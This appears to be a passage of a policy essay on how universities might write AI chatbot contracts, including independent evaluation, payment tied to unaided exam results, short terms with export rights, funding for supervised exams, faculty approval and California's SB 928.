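The equity study in the teachers' standard is a useful model. The academy or an independent academic institution chooses the researchers, who control the methods and conclusions. The vendor pays for the study but cannot suppress the findings. However, only the academy and the union can enforce these terms, not schools, and their only recourse is the standard's process for notice, discussion and repair. A university should therefore put the same terms in its own contract.

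Privacy rules can hinder evaluation. If the university deletes every conversation at the end of a session, as the academy intends to do with its own, it cannot later tell whether students used the chatbot as a tutor or had it do their work. Keeping everyone's conversations would be excessive and would add to students' fear of monitoring. A reasonable compromise is to record how often each class uses the chatbot and read conversations only from students who consent.

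Setting aside 1% of California State's $13 million would provide $130,000 a year, which would probably pay for an analyst but not for a large trial with new exams. The vendor could still hinder the work by sending only campus-wide totals, so the clause specifies records for each class. The university might also want to hide an embarrassing result, so the clause limits its power too.

### Payment tied to unaided results

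A stronger version would make part of the vendor's income depend on the exam results:

> The university will withhold 10% of the yearly price until the evaluator reports. The vendor loses this amount if classes using its course tool score lower on the unaided exam than classes using the ordinary product, and the difference is larger than chance would explain.

Universities now pay AI vendors the same amount however much students learn. A clause tying payment to student learning would give the vendor a financial reason to improve it. The clause can fairly apply only to a tool that the vendor controls and some classes don't use, such as a course assistant, so that classes with and without it can be compared. Comparing this year's exam scores with last year's would penalise a vendor such as OpenAI for the effects of Gemini and other free chatbots.

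Chance is the next problem. Take a trial with 48 classes in each group, which has a margin of error of about 0.14 SD, and a withheld payment of $1.3 million:

| True effect of the tool | Chance that the vendor loses the payment | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | $32,500 |
| −0.1 SD | about 29% | about $375,000 |
| −0.2 SD | about 80% | about $1 million |

A vendor with a harmless product would therefore risk little, but a product that lowered scores by 0.1 SD would usually not trigger the penalty. If the university withheld the money whenever the tool's classes scored any lower, a harmless product would fail half the time. The vendor would then expect to lose $650,000 a year and would probably add that to the price.

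Schools have paid companies by results before, with discouraging outcomes. In 1969, the school district in Texarkana hired a company whose pay depended on pupils' test gains. The company's lessons turned out to have included questions from the test. The federal Office of Economic Opportunity ran a larger experiment in 1970–71, with six companies in 18 school districts. Overall, their pupils did no better than the comparison groups. Those companies did the teaching themselves, so they had more influence over results than a chatbot vendor does.

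Both sides would also have a motive to distort the results, because the vendor earns more if scores are good and the university saves money if they are bad. An evaluator with no stake in the payment would have to choose the exam, keep its questions secret and arrange the grading. Few universities could manage this well for a 10% payment.

Tying renewal to the evaluation would be simpler:

> The university may renew only after the evaluator has published results from at least one unaided exam.

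The clause would give both the vendor and the university a reason to finish the study, without punishing the vendor for a bad result. The university would also have better evidence than sign-in figures when it decides whether to continue the agreement. A weak exam in one easy course would technically satisfy the clause, so the contract should name the courses in advance.

### Short terms and a usable exit

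> The agreement runs for one year. The university can end it for any reason on 60 days' notice, without penalty. For 90 days after it ends, users can export their conversations, files and assistant instructions in standard formats.

California State's renewal allows cancellation each year, and the University of California's agreement lasts one year, so large vendors will evidently accept such terms. No study shows that these terms protect learning. Their value depends on whether the university has evidence to act on and is willing to act.

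The export period should cover a summer holiday. The teachers' standard provides for at least 30 days. Anthropic's help page *Claude for Teachers* says that the company returns a departing district's data on request and deletes its own copies within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. A lecturer away in July and August could miss either deadline.

A short term may cost more. Suppose a vendor offers three years at a fixed $13 million a year, or a one-year contract for 10% more, renewable at the same price. A university that stays all three years pays $3.9 million more with one-year contracts. One that leaves after the first year pays $1.3 million extra for that year but avoids two payments of $13 million, saving $24.7 million overall. The one-year contract is cheaper on average if the chance of leaving after a year is above about 14%. This ignores the cost of a replacement, which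 would raise that figure.

The contract should require the evaluator's report at least a month before the deadline for giving notice of exit. If the notice deadline falls in May and the evaluator reports in July, the university has to decide whether to renew before it knows the result, which makes the exit right useless. Even with good timing, administrators may renew out of habit, or because they have already told students that access will continue.

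### Money for supervised exams

> In each year of the agreement, the university will spend an amount equal to 10% of the agreement's price on exams or oral assessments that students take without AI, in addition to what it spent on such assessments in the year before it signed.

A contract term that funds assessments of whether students can work unaided is the one most directly connected to independent reasoning. It would also give students a reason to practise. The rise in A grades that Chirikov found in homework-heavy courses supports the case for such a term.

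Ten percent of California State's price is $1.3 million a year. If an invigilator earning $30 an hour watches 40 students for two hours, and a grader earning $40 an hour spends 15 minutes on each paper, each student's exam costs $11.50 ($1.50 for invigilation and $10 for grading), not counting rooms or writing the questions. The money would cover about 113,000 exams, or one for roughly a quarter of the university's students. A 20-minute oral exam by an instructor earning $60 an hour would cost $20, so the same money would cover 65,000 oral exams.

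The second sentence is meant to stop a university from evading the promise by relabelling exams it already holds. The harder problem is that nobody would enforce the promise. OpenAI has no reason to sue a university for holding too few exams, and students are not parties to the contract. The commitment should therefore go in the governing board's public resolution approving the purchase, where faculty and students can at least hold the board to it. Asking the vendor to provide the money would not solve this, because the vendor could raise its price by the same amount.

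### Faculty approval and California's law

> The agreement takes effect for teaching only after the faculty senate has had 60 days to examine the full draft and has voted to approve it. Each renewal requires a new vote.

The University of California administration went ahead with its deal 29 days after the Academic Council learned it was pending. A 60-day review would have lasted until late December, after the planned start, so the administration would have had to consult earlier or delay access.

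Universities have good reason to ask faculty about AI purchases, because faculty know which skills a first course has to teach and where a chatbot would interfere. But there is no evidence that students learn more at universities where faculty approve these purchases. Faculty also have other interests, such as workload and job security, and may reject a product that would help students. If faculty voted only on AI for teaching, the university could still buy AI for its finance office without their approval.

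An administration could avoid the vote by calling the purchase a pilot. Limiting the length or size of pilots would help prevent this. An administration could also avoid the vote by consulting a committee it had appointed itself, so the clause names the elected senate.

Senator Sabrina Cervantes introduced a related California bill, SB 928, in January 2026. At first it only stated an intent to protect California State University employees from "the encroachment of artificial intelligence". Cervantes complained that the university's OpenAI contract had gone ahead without faculty consent. The final bill requires the instructor of record for every California State course to be a person who meets the university's rules for faculty. It applies the same principle to other faculty positions, including librarians, counsellors and coaches. According to CalMatters' *SB 928* (2026), the Senate passed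 the bill 37–0, the Assembly passed it 74–0, and the governor approved it on August 27.

The law mostly guards against AI replacing faculty, which has hardly happened yet. In *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them*, Zinshteyn (2026) found few examples of the university trying to do this. Kevin Wehr, the union's bargaining leader, said the union wanted to act before the technology got ahead of it.

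SB 928 leaves most teaching questions open. It explicitly allows employees to use AI tools in serving students, and it doesn't require faculty consent to AI contracts. A university could comply by naming one qualified instructor for a course of 500 students in which a chatbot answers most questions and drafts most feedback. The law ensures that a human teacher is responsible for the course, which may help students indirectly, but it doesn't limit what students can delegate to AI.

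### What teaching and assessment have to do

A vendor can control how its own product behaves on university accounts and what records it hands over, but it can't promise that students will reason without AI, because they can open another chatbot. A contract with a vendor also doesn't oblige the university to teach differently. The teachers' standard states that it places no new duties on schools.

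The weight of exams is probably the strongest tool a university has. Take the student from the earlier example, whose homework score rises from 80 to 94.4 when she uses AI while her exam score falls from 70 to 56. This is how her final grade changes under two grading schemes:

| Weights | Grade before | Grade after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% homework, 50% exam | 75.0 | 75.2 | +0.2 |
| 30% homework, 70% exam | 73.0 | 67.5 | −5.5 |

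Under the first scheme, she loses nothing by delegating her homework and saves a lot of time. Under the second, she loses more than five points by delegating it, whichever chatbot she used. Requiring students to pass the exam to pass the course would have a similar effect on those near the pass mark.

Giving exams more weight has drawbacks too. Exams suit some subjects badly, add to stress and leave less room for long projects. A history department might prefer a 15-minute conversation about each student's essay. The University of California workgroup recommends assignments that show how a student's work developed, such as successive drafts, and others in which students criticise AI-written text. It also wants campuses to pay for training in how to design these assignments. Drafts are weaker protection than a supervised exam, because a chatbot can write them too.

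New York City has banned student use of AI in elementary, middle and most high schools for one year. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the city's teachers' union, supports both the ban and the Microsoft agreement, and wants trained teachers to examine the products before the city lifts the ban. A university has less power to keep adults from using AI, but it can require first-year students to do their statistics problems in a supervised room, without laptops, for two hours a week.
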